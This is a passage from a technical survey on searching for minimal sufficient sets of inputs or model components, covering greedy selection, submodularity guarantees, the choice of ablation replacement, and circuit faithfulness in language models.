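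Peña and Nilsson's proof also assumes exact scores. With finite data, they could guarantee the right answer only as the sample size tends to infinity. For a trained model with random replacement, the search has to estimate each score from several draws. In the parity example, ten draws per test work well because the search mistakes a relevant bit for an irrelevant one only if all ten outputs happen to match the original, a 1 in 1,024 chance. A single pass then takes 10,000 model runs and wrongly drops one of the three bits about 0.3 per cent of the time.

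Most effects are weaker than this one. The number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many draws. Also, if the search mistakenly drops one of the three bits, the other two will show no effect either.

Testing many subsets can also take too much computation. Scoring a subset of a trained model's inputs takes a few runs, but in feature selection it can mean training a new model, and 500,000 training runs are rarely practical. Removing variables from the full model can reveal a pattern only if the model has learned it. Guyon and Elisseeff describe gene studies with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and usually fewer than 100 patients. A model trained on all of those variables may never learn a three-way pattern.

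### Components that cancel each other

Removing components one at a time can fail in a different way, as the six-component network from Hadad and colleagues shows. In that network, c₁ alone computes the output, x₂. The two copies of x₁ (c₂ and c₃) cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂ (c₄ and c₅), and c₆ is always 0. The table shows what happens when a search replaces one component of the full network with 0.

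| Component removed | What the rest computes | Still x₂ for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0 | No |
| c₂ or c₃ | x₁ XOR x₂ | No |
| c₄ or c₅ | x₁ | No |
| c₆ | x₂ | Yes |

The search can remove only c₆. Because c₆ always outputs 0, removing it changes none of the other rows, so removing any other component still breaks the network. The search stops with five components, although one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues present this set as an example of quasi-minimality, a weak condition that requires only one indispensable component. By their definitions, the set is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five breaks the network.

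A search by single removals fails on the cancelling pairs because it cannot remove both members at once. Forward selection finishes in its first step, when it tries c₁ alone.

Cancellation can also occur without exclusive-or. In a second example from Hadad and colleagues, a small network receives a number x between 0 and 1. Each of its three hidden units passes x on, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x. The third unit alone would give the same output, but a search that removes one unit at a time keeps all three, because removing the first or the third changes the output to 0 and removing the second changes it to 2x. Adding more cancelling pairs can make the difference in size between the set this search keeps and the smallest sufficient set arbitrarily large. With 50 pairs, the search keeps all 101 hidden units when one would be enough.

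Both networks violate monotonicity. In the six-component network, for example, {c₁} is sufficient and {c₁, c₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under monotonicity, even a single pass of removals ends at a subset-minimal set.

A search that continues past the first failure can sometimes find a smaller sufficient set. Suppose BackSelect, the removal procedure in Sufficient Input Subsets, scores each set by the share of the four possible inputs for which the set outputs x₂, and runs until nothing remains. After it removes c₆, every further removal lowers the score to 0.5, so the next choice is a tie. If it removes c₂, then removing c₃ brings the score back to 1, because the two cancel. With random tie-breaking, the smallest sufficient set on the path is {c₁} in 8 cases out of 15, a pair such as {c₃, c₅} in 3, and a set of three in the other 4.

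### No ordering of subsets is impossible

No selection procedure that skips subsets can be guaranteed to find the best set of a given size, however clever its rule for adding and removing variables. *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem* (Cover and Van Campenhout, 1977) proves this for the task of telling two classes apart from a chosen set of measurements, with subsets ranked by their probability of error. Adding a measurement can never raise the lowest achievable error, but any ranking that meets this constraint can occur, even when the measurements follow a joint normal distribution. The scores of the subsets a search has tried therefore do not determine whether an untried subset of the same size is better.

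Peña and Nilsson proved the same for variables with any finite number of values. The following example uses their construction. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients have a disease, and that three tests, A, B and C, never come back positive in healthy people. A diagnosis is then wrong only when a sick patient is negative on every test the doctor uses. Of all patients, 6 per cent are positive on all three tests, 4 per cent on A and B only, 4 per cent on A and C only, 1 per cent on B and C only, 1 per cent on A only, 2 per cent on B only and 2 per cent on C only.

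| Tests used | Patients wrongly diagnosed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A | 5% |
| B or C | 7% |
| A and B, or A and C | 2% |
| B and C | 1% |
| All three | 0% |

Forward selection picks A, the best single test, and can then do no better than 2 per cent with two tests, so it misses the best pair, B and C. Backward elimination drops A first, so it finds the best pair but can no longer reach the best single test. Both methods fail at one size because they produce nested sets, and the best pair here does not contain the best single test.

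This example has no synergy. Every pair of tests is redundant, and forward selection goes wrong because A overlaps with B and with C more than B and C overlap with each other.

The general proof extends this example. A sick patient who is negative on every test in a subset and positive on the rest adds to the error of that subset and of every smaller subset inside it. One can therefore go through the subsets from the lowest intended error to the highest, adding enough such patients for each to raise its error above the previous one's. Peña and Nilsson add that the best subset's error can be smaller, by any factor, than that of every other subset of the same size. Their guarantee for backward search still holds because it applies to finding the smallest subset that loses no accuracy. Finding the best subset of a fixed size can still require checking every subset of that size.

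### Data points that matter as a group

The same difficulty arises when searching for the data points that most influence a statistical result. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, looked for the k observations that change a regression estimate most when they are deleted and the line is refitted. In one of their examples, with five points, the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three. A greedy search deletes that point first and never restores it, so it misses that set.

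A line through the origin makes the arithmetic easy to check, because its slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Suppose the data are one point at (1, 8), three at (2, 6) and one at (3, 0), and the task is to find the deletions that lower the slope most.

| Points deleted | Slope of the new line | Fall in slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44/22 = 2.00 | – |
| (1, 8) | 36/21 = 1.71 | 0.29 |
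| One point at (2, 6) | 32/18 = 1.78 | 0.22 |
| (1, 8) and two points at (2, 6) | 12/13 = 0.92 | 1.08 |
| All three points at (2, 6) | 8/10 = 0.80 | 1.20 |

The point at (1, 8) has the largest effect by itself, but the best group of three leaves it out. Konrad and Kuschnig's formula shows why. Let r be a point's residual, its vertical distance from the original line. The fall in slope is the sum of xr over the deleted points, divided by the sum of x² over the remaining points. The deleted points' contributions to the numerator add up, but each deletion also shrinks the denominator, which increases the effect of the other deletions. Deleting a point at (2, 6) reduces the denominator by 4, while deleting (1, 8) reduces it by only 1.

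Trying every group is rarely possible. Checking all groups of 10 among 100 observations would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. Konrad and Kuschnig avoid this by starting with a guess η for the largest possible fall. For a fixed guess, the best group consists of the k points with the highest values of xr + ηx², so one ranking finds it. The fall that this group produces becomes the next guess, and the procedure repeats until the group stops changing. In the example, a first guess of 0 selects (1, 8) and two of the points at (2, 6), which gives a fall of 1.08. Ranking again with that guess selects all three points at (2, 6), and the next ranking selects the same three, so the procedure stops. The method is exact, but it relies on this ratio and does not carry over to arbitrary value functions.

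Konrad and Kuschnig compared greedy search with exact answers on data from seven trials of microcredit, small loans to people with low incomes. In two of the trials, deleting a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Greedy search often came close to the largest possible change while choosing different observations. In the Mongolian trial, this happened for deletions that raise the estimate. The greedy result stayed close in value even as its choice of observations differed more and more from the best one. For deletions that lower the estimate, the best group changed sharply at one size. Greedy search could not make the same change, and its shortfall kept growing as the groups got larger.

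## When greedy search is provably close to the best

Greedy search can come close to the best value while choosing the wrong elements, as it often did on the microcredit data. For one class of value functions, called submodular, forward selection is guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best value.

### Diminishing returns

A value function is *submodular* if an element never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, for every S ⊆ T and every element i outside T,

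v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

The three medical tests in the earlier example behave this way if the value is the share of patients whose disease the tests detect. Test B detects 13 per cent of patients by itself but adds only 3 per cent after test A, because A has already detected the other 10 per cent.

Submodularity can be checked using pairs of elements. *Submodularity in Statistics* (Johnson, Stine and Foster, 2016) gives an equivalent definition in which T has just one more element than S. Rearranged, this definition requires the interaction between any two elements to be zero or negative, whichever other elements are present. Elements of a submodular function can therefore be additive or redundant, but never synergistic.

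The guarantees below also assume that adding an element never lowers the score, and that v(∅) = 0. If v(∅) is not zero, they apply to the gain over v(∅).

### At least 63 per cent of the best value

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*, proved that k steps of forward selection reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest value that any k elements can have. The argument follows the gap between the current value v(S) and that highest value, OPT:

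1. Adding the whole of the best set to S would close the gap, because the combined set is worth at least OPT.
2. Under submodularity, the separate gains of the added elements sum to at least their joint gain, and so to at least the gap.
3. There are at most k of these elements, so one of them has a gain of at least 1/k of the gap.
4. Forward selection adds the element with the largest gain, so it also closes at least 1/k of the gap.

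After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT. This is always less than OPT/e, so greedy search reaches more than 63 per cent of OPT. The guarantee is higher for small k, at 75 per cent for two elements and 65.1 per cent for ten. In the medical example, forward selection's two tests detect the disease in 18 per cent of patients and the best pair detects it in 19 per cent, so the search reached about 95 per cent of the best value.

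A better guarantee requires much more computation. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied a search that starts from every possible group of q elements and completes each one greedily. For sets of ten, the guarantee rises to 68.8 per cent with q = 1 and 72.5 per cent with q = 2. Each increase of one in q multiplies the number of calls by roughly the number of elements. They proved that no algorithm with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

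### Reaching a threshold with few elements

A search for a minimal sufficient set instead fixes the score and tries to keep the set small. The simplest version is set cover, where the task is to choose the fewest sets from a list that together contain all n items. If k sets are enough, one of them must contain at least 1/k of the items still uncovered, so the greedy choice covers at least that many. The notes *Set Cover (unweighted version)* use this to show that greedy search needs at most 1 + ln n times the smallest possible number of sets, or about eight times for 1,000 items.

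Wolsey (1982), in *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem*, extended the analysis to submodular functions in general. One form of the bound follows from the argument above. Let k be the size of the smallest set that reaches the threshold τ, and let δ be the amount by which forward selection was still short of τ just before its last addition. The shortfall starts at τ and loses at least 1/k of its size at each step, so the search adds at most

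1 + k ln(τ/δ)

elements. Suppose that τ is 0.85 and the smallest sufficient set has three words. If the score was 0.80 before the last addition, forward selection has chosen at most nine words. If it was 0.849, the limit is 21. In set cover the shortfall cannot be less than one item, which is why the bound depends only on n. A probability has no such minimum step, and algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* includes covering problems where the quantities in Wolsey's bound have no fixed limit.

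If the function is submodular, the formula also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set. For example, if forward selection needed 12 words and was 0.05 short of the target before adding the last one, the smallest sufficient set has at least four words.

Backward elimination has no comparable guarantee. Suppose element A is worth 10 points, and ten other elements each duplicate a different one of those points and add 0.1 of their own. With a threshold of 10, forward selection picks A and stops. Backward elimination removes A first, because removing A doesn't lower the total, while removing any other element lowers it by 0.1. It must then keep all ten of the others to meet the threshold. With more elements of this kind, the difference in set size can be arbitrarily large.

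### The submodularity ratio

Many value functions are not submodular but come close. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced a measure of how close. For a set L and a group S of at most k elements outside it, they divide the sum of the single gains by the joint gain:

Σ_(i ∈ S) [v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L)] / [v(L ∪ S) − v(L)].

The *submodularity ratio* γ is the lowest value of this fraction over all such groups S and every L inside the set that forward selection returns. For a submodular function the fraction is never below 1. If γ is smaller, the single gains in step 2 of the proof still sum to at least γ times the gap, so each addition closes at least γ/k of it. Forward selection then reaches at least

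1 − e^(−γ)

of the best value. The guarantee is 39 per cent for γ = 0.5 and just under 10 per cent for γ = 0.1.

In the AND model, neither element has a gain alone and the pair has a gain of 1, so the fraction is (0 + 0)/1 = 0 and the guaranteed lower bound for forward selection is also 0. In the OR model, the fraction for the pair is (1 + 1)/1 = 2, so the pair does not weaken the guarantee. γ is still only 1 for OR, because the minimum includes single-element groups, whose fraction is always 1.

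The replacement value also affects the ratio. If coin tosses replace the removed bits in the AND model, each bit alone gains 0.25 and the pair gains 0.75. The ratio becomes 2/3, which guarantees greedy search 49 per cent of the best gain.

Greedy search can succeed even when the ratio is low. Forward selection, for example, still solves the AND case when there are only two elements.

The ratio also gives guarantees for searches that make fewer calls. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version of forward selection that tries only a random sample of the candidates at each step. To choose 100 elements from 10,000, it can try 231 candidates per step, which takes about 23,000 calls instead of nearly a million. The guarantee then holds on average and is 10 percentage points lower.

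### Two predictors that matter only as a difference

Das and Kempe developed the ratio for linear regression, where the elements are predictor variables and the value is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the fitted model explains. R² never falls when a variable joins the model, but it isn't always submodular. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with four observations from Miller's textbook *Subset Selection in Regression*:

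| Variable | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1000 | −1000 | −1000 | 1000 |
| X₂ | 1002 | −999 | −1001 | 998 |
| X₃ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The outcome Y is exactly X₁ − X₂, so those two predictors together have an R² of 1. Separately, X₁ has an R² of 0 and X₂ has an R² of 0.0000025, because the difference between them is small compared with the large values they share. The submodularity ratio is therefore at most 0.0000025.

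Forward selection starts with X₃, which has an R² of 0.2. Neither of the other two variables then improves the fit noticeably, so a search that stops when the fit stops improving will keep only X₃. If it continues, it reaches an R² of 1 at the third step, with one more variable than it needs. Backward elimination removes X₃ first, without lowering R², and keeps the right pair.

The loss can be worse than this. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2017) gives a family of examples with three predictors in which the best pair always explains all of the variance. The pair chosen by forward selection explains 4.9 per cent when the correlation within the best pair is 0.995, and 0.05 per cent when it is 0.99995.

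The same kind of cancellation can involve any number of variables. Johnson and colleagues describe p predictors that each contain a small part of the outcome and a lot of noise, which cancels only when all p are added together. Any smaller model has an R² near 0, while the full model has an R² of 1. Much as with parity, a search that adds one variable at a time has almost nothing to guide it, even though the model is linear.

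### Ratios measured on data

Das and Kempe measured the ratio on one synthetic dataset and two real ones: Boston house prices, with 15 predictors, and life expectancy in 65 countries, with 29 predictors. They kept the problems small enough to find the best sets of two to eight predictors by exhaustive search. Forward selection matched or nearly matched the best R² on all three datasets.

Greedy search performed much better than the guarantee required. On the real data the ratio was above 0.2 but mostly below 0.4, and a ratio of 0.4 guarantees only 33 per cent of the best possible result. On the synthetic data the ratio was close to 1.

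One reason for the difference is that the worst group determines γ, even if adding that group would barely raise R². Das and Kempe recalculated the ratio without groups that would raise the current R² by 20 per cent or less. If the missing part of the best set is such a group, forward selection has already reached at least 83 per cent of the best R². The new estimates for the real data ranged from 0.8 to 1.74.

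Correlation between predictors is a poor guide to whether greedy search will work. Both real datasets contained pairs of highly correlated predictors, which earlier theory treated as a sign that greedy search might fail. But such a pair is a problem only if the outcome depends on the difference between the two predictors. If Y in Miller's example were X₁ + X₂ instead, either predictor alone would explain nearly all of it.

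Johnson and colleagues studied a search that stops when no remaining variable looks significant, commonly taken to mean that every remaining variable has a t-statistic (its coefficient divided by its standard error) below 2 in size. They calculated that if the ratio is above 0.8, neither of two remaining variables can have a t-statistic above 3.46 when the model includes both. The search may still miss a useful pair, but not one with a very strong effect.

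### Why the guarantee depends on refitting

Elenberg and colleagues extended the result beyond linear regression to models fitted by maximising a log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the data. The value of a set S is the highest log-likelihood the model can reach when it is refitted using only the variables in S.

*Restricted strong concavity* means that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least some amount m > 0, and *restricted smoothness* means that it curves by at most M. Both need to hold only between models with few non-zero coefficients. Elenberg and colleagues proved that when both conditions hold, γ is at least m/M, so forward selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−m/M) of the best value.

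The proof uses the slope gᵢ of the log-likelihood with respect to the coefficient of each new variable i, measured at the best fit using the variables in L. Because the log-likelihood has curvature at most M, adding variable i alone gains at least gᵢ²/(2M). Because the curvature is at least m, adding a whole group gains at most the sum of gᵢ²/(2m) over its members. The sum of the single gains is therefore at least m/M times the joint gain.

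This rules out the AND pattern. If no single variable in a group improves the fit, every slope is zero. A concave function with zero slopes is already at its maximum, so the group as a whole can't improve the fit either. Near-cancellation, as in Miller's data, is still possible, but it makes m very small, which weakens the guarantee. The theorem covers sparse linear and logistic regression, among other models, when m is above zero for the data.

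The guarantee does not carry over to a trained neural network under masking, because the network's weights stay fixed and v(S) is the score they produce from the remaining elements. For example, Hadad and colleagues' network has three hidden units that each pass on x, the second with a negative sign. If the output weights could be refitted for every subset, any one unit would be enough and adding others would do no harm, as in the OR case. With the weights fixed, the first unit alone gives x, but the first two together give 0. Refitting would have prevented this by setting the second unit's weight to zero. A fixed network also need not be concave in its inputs, so it can compute AND or exclusive-or, where adding either element alone gains nothing but adding both changes the score.

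Carter and colleagues remark that assumptions such as convexity and submodularity are inappropriate for functions estimated by machine learning. They did not measure a submodularity ratio, but their handwritten 9 supports the point. Its score falls and then recovers, while the guarantees require that adding an element never lowers the score.

The SIS paper proves that the method works for certain forms of function, including the weighted sums and the maximum or minimum of group scores described earlier. Another form is a score that falls as certain elements move away from a fixed pattern. If the threshold equals the score of the original input, SIS then returns a single set containing the elements that are closer to the pattern than their replacement values are. Backward elimination can succeed even when the ratio γ is 0. For example, when the score is the maximum of group scores and each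 group scores nothing until it is complete, γ can be 0 and forward selection has no guarantee, but SIS still recovers every group exactly.

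## How the replacement for removed parts changes the result

Because v(S) depends on what replaces the removed elements, the same model and the same input can have different minimal sets.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants as income minus debt, both in units of £10,000, and approves those who score 4 or more. One applicant has an income of 6 and a debt of 1, which gives a score of 5. The average applicant has an income of 6 and a debt of 4.

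| Elements kept | Score with removed values set to zero | Score with removed values set to the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Income | 6 | 2 |
| Debt | −1 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The smallest sufficient set is {income} if removed inputs are replaced with zeros, and {debt} if they are replaced with averages. Both answers are right, but they depend on different comparisons. The applicant gets the loan because of their income when compared with somebody who has no income and no debt, and because of their low debt when compared with the average applicant, who has the same income.

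### What each replacement measures

With *zeros*, v(S) is the model's score when the removed parts are set to zero. This requires no data, but zero has no special meaning for most components inside a network. If an attention head always outputs a value near 10, later layers may rely on that constant, and setting it to zero disrupts them. The head then looks necessary even though it carries no information about the particular input.

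Replacing a part's output with its *mean* over a dataset removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what they share. If the next word in every text should be a name, the mean preserves the signal that a name comes next, so a search will not find the parts that produce this signal. The mean can also be a value that later layers have never received, such as 0 for a component that outputs 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest.

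*Sampling* replaces the removed values with values from other inputs in the data, and v(S) is the average score over many draws. For a model that only adds and subtracts, like the bank's, this average equals the score with mean values, but for other models they can differ. Each sampled value is realistic by itself but may contradict the parts that stay. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes *deletion*, where the model loses information about the input, from *spoofing*, where the replacement supplies false information. For example, making a head output the name "Gary" from another sentence can do more damage than making it output no information.

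A *contrasting input* differs from the original in one chosen respect. In a common test, the 2019 language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and the replacement values come from the same sentence with different names. v(S) then measures how much of the difference between the two sentences the parts in S carry. Anything the sentences have in common stays in place, so the search cannot detect the parts that handle it. The result also depends on which contrasting input is used. For the loan, {income} is sufficient when the contrast is a refused applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, but {debt} is sufficient when the contrast is one with an income of 6 and a debt of 5. Li and Janson add that building such pairs takes human judgement and may be impossible for some tasks.

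Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives a formula for the difference between the effect of replacing a component's value with its value on a contrasting input and the effect of deleting the component. The formula applies to an idealised model where components add their contributions to the output. If a component contributes 4 on both inputs, swapping its value changes nothing, while deleting it removes 4. If it contributes 0 on the original input and 3 on the contrasting one, swapping adds 3, while deleting changes nothing. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other. Khemais looked for this difference in five cases on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, and found it in most of them, but it was weak or absent in at least one.

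Li and Janson's *optimal ablation* replaces each removed component with a constant, trained to keep the altered model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over the task. v(S) then measures the best the model can do when the removed parts carry no information about the particular input. A random replacement drawn independently of the input cannot do better, because its average loss is an average over the constants it might draw, and none of them has a lower loss than the best constant. Any loss above this minimum comes from spoofing.

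On the names task, Li and Janson removed GPT-2 small's attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, the loss with the learned constant was 33.0 per cent of the loss with the mean, 17.7 per cent of that with sampling and 11.1 per cent of that with zero. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage from the older replacements.

Learned constants have drawbacks too. Like the mean, they can supply information that all the task's inputs share. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are removed, so each new set S requires new training. Greedy search tries thousands of sets, so this retraining makes it impractical.

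Adding *random noise* is another option, but the noisy value still contains part of the original. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares noise with swapping in a different word, which leaves a normal sentence. Li and Janson compared noise with learned constants in a study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They hid the subject of a sentence, then restored the original output of five neighbouring attention layers at a time. When they hid the subject with a learned constant, the best group recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7 per cent on average. With noise, the figures were 20.2 and 7.0 per cent, so the best group stood out much less.

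### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to minimal sets is that a heavily masked input is unlike anything in the training data. A set may pass the test for sufficiency only because of how the model responds to such unusual inputs.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) provided early evidence for this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They used *input reduction*, a form of backward elimination that deletes words of low importance for as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance from gradients and followed several orders of deletion at once to find the shortest result. They tested models that answer questions about a passage (SQuAD) or an image (VQA), and models that judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence.

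The shortened texts averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 on SNLI. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

People, unlike the models, did much worse with the shortened texts. Their accuracy on VQA fell from 76.1 per cent with the full question to 40.6 per cent with the shortened one. On SQuAD, their F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. Feng and colleagues also showed people a shortened text beside one with words removed at random, and people preferred each about half the time.

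Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, because standard training doesn't train models to give low confidence when the input supports no answer. The first word removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". The passage described where two teams had practised, so a reader could no longer tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

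Strange behaviour on short texts may be only part of the explanation. The passage, image or first sentence was left whole, so the model could still use it. Feng and colleagues also gave 150 of the shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different architecture, which made the same prediction for 81.3 per cent of them. Such agreement is unlikely if each model responds in its own arbitrary way. SNLI's second sentences are known to contain clues to the right label, and both models may have learned these clues.

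### Do unrecognisable pixels carry real signal?

Carter and colleagues (2020) raised the same question about images. They use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where parts of an image that mean nothing to people are strong evidence for a classifier. On average, their CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident when given only the selected 5 per cent of pixels than when given the whole image. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these reduced images got 19.2 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 94 per cent for people shown full images. On ImageNet, the pixels sufficient to classify a pizza were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

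Carter and colleagues argue that these pixels carry real statistical signal in the benchmarks. To test this, they reduced every training and test image to its selected pixels and trained new networks on the reduced images. If the pixels only exploited a quirk of the original network, a new network should have learned little from them. A ResNet18 trained this way classified 95.0 per cent of the reduced test images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for a network trained and tested on full images. A network trained and tested on 5 per cent of pixels chosen at random reached 51.3 per cent. On ImageNet, networks trained on 10 per cent of the pixels reached 71.4 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for the original network on full images.

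The test has a weakness because the pattern of selected pixels could reveal the class, whatever the pixels themselves show. The original network used the whole image to select the pixels, and the selection was designed to support its prediction. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. The table gives the test accuracy of each newly trained network.

| Training and test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
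|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Pixels selected by a ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Pixels selected by a ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Pixels selected by a VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depended much more on which network selected the pixels than on which network learned from them. A ResNet20 was more accurate with 5 per cent of the pixels, selected by a ResNet18, than with complete images, as expected if the selection passes on the ResNet18's predictions.

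The random pixels are better evidence of real signal, because their selection cannot reveal the class. Given only 5 per cent of each image, the networks were five times as accurate as guessing. But this does not show that a network trained on full images uses the same signal. As described earlier, even a second copy of the ResNet18 misclassified most of the reduced images. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that different networks learn different patterns. The networks' arbitrary responses to heavily masked images could also explain the errors.

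### Training models on masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. But a model's response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on its random starting values and its designers' choices. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher explains its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's response to a token that never appeared in its training data.

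Their solution is to include masked inputs in training. Each batch contains the normal texts and a copy of each that has the same label but only 5 to 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. It raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the difference between replacement methods.

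Without this training, the choice of replacement affected accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in two datasets and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they used a mask token or stopped the model from attending to the removed words. Replacing word vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse. Averaging over plausible words proposed by a language model was often more than 10 points worse, although it produces the most natural texts. They treat lower accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but plausible words could also lower accuracy by changing a text's meaning.

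The new training also changed how sufficient small sets appeared to be. On SNLI, an ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident with the best sets from a random search than with the full text, while a model trained on masked inputs was 15.4 points less confident. On the other datasets, sufficiency changed little. The method requires training a new model, so it cannot explain the predictions of a model already in use.

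Hase and colleagues taught a model to give the original label for a masked text. Feng and colleagues did almost the opposite, training their models to be unsure about the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The shortest sufficient questions on SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and people's F1 score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

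For images, Carter and colleagues dropped a random 20 per cent of pixels in both training and testing. The sufficient sets became larger. Accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points on blurred or otherwise corrupted images and fell by 1 to 3 points on normal images.

### Circuit scores under different replacements

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on what replaces the removed parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a circuit that other researchers had found by hand for the names task in GPT-2 small. Its faithfulness is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names when only the circuit is intact, as a percentage of the gap in the full model. The original researchers replaced the heads outside the circuit with their mean outputs and reported 87 per cent.

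Using sampled values instead of means lowered the score. Replacing individual edges instead of whole heads raised it, in one version to a median well above 100 per cent. The score also rose when Miller and colleagues computed the means from more sentences. It varied widely between sentences, so the average can be near 100 per cent even when the circuit does not match the model on many of them.

A tiny transformer with known workings shows why the replacement can change which circuit is correct. The model reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with zero removes this information, so the circuit must include the edge. A value sampled from another input carries the same positions, so the edge can be left out. An earlier study tested three search algorithms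 that used sampling, but compared their results with the circuit required under zero replacement, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit required under sampling and found that all three recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. For the names task, they recommend replacing removed parts with zeros to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and with mean values to find one that only chooses which name.

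Li and Janson searched for circuits in GPT-2 small under several replacements. For circuits with 1,000 edges, learned constants gave a loss 32 per cent lower than contrasting inputs, 62 per cent lower than means and 88 per cent lower than sampling. The hand-identified circuit also compared most favourably with other circuits under learned constants. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29 per cent lower, while under the other replacements, smaller circuits had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of learned constants because the hand-identified circuit came from a thorough study of the model, but their argument assumes that the circuit was right.

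In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested how the replacement used in a search affects the result. They took one method, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, and ran it with three replacements. They then scored all the circuits using contrasting inputs. The score measures distance from perfect faithfulness across many circuit sizes, so lower is better. Random circuits scored 0.75 on GPT-2 small and 0.72 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

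| Replacement used in the search | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting input | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned constant | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Contrasting inputs gave the best result on both models, by a wide margin on GPT-2 small and a narrow one on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the search and the scoring used the same replacement. They also tested the method on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check the edges directly. There, the mean scored 0.78, the learned constant 0.77 and contrasting inputs 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Contrasting inputs lost their advantage when the scoring no longer used them, though the differences are small and come from one model.

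## Comparison with attribution scores and single ablations

Attribution scores and minimal sets can both depend on what replaces the removed elements. They differ mainly in how they treat elements that work together or can substitute for each other.

### Three ways to score an element

*Single ablation* removes one element from the intact model and measures how far the score falls:

v(N) − v(N \ {i}).

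Scoring all n elements takes n + 1 model calls. Backward elimination makes the same measurements in its first step, before it removes anything.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Add the elements to the empty set one at a time, in some order, and record how much the score rises when element i joins. The Shapley value is the average of this gain over all n! possible orders, which equals

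φᵢ = Σ_(S ⊆ N \ {i}) [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which the elements of S, and no others, come before i. The gains in any order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the Shapley values do too. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets. Most programs instead average the gains over a random sample of orders, which takes about n evaluations of v per order, or use one of the SHAP approximations.

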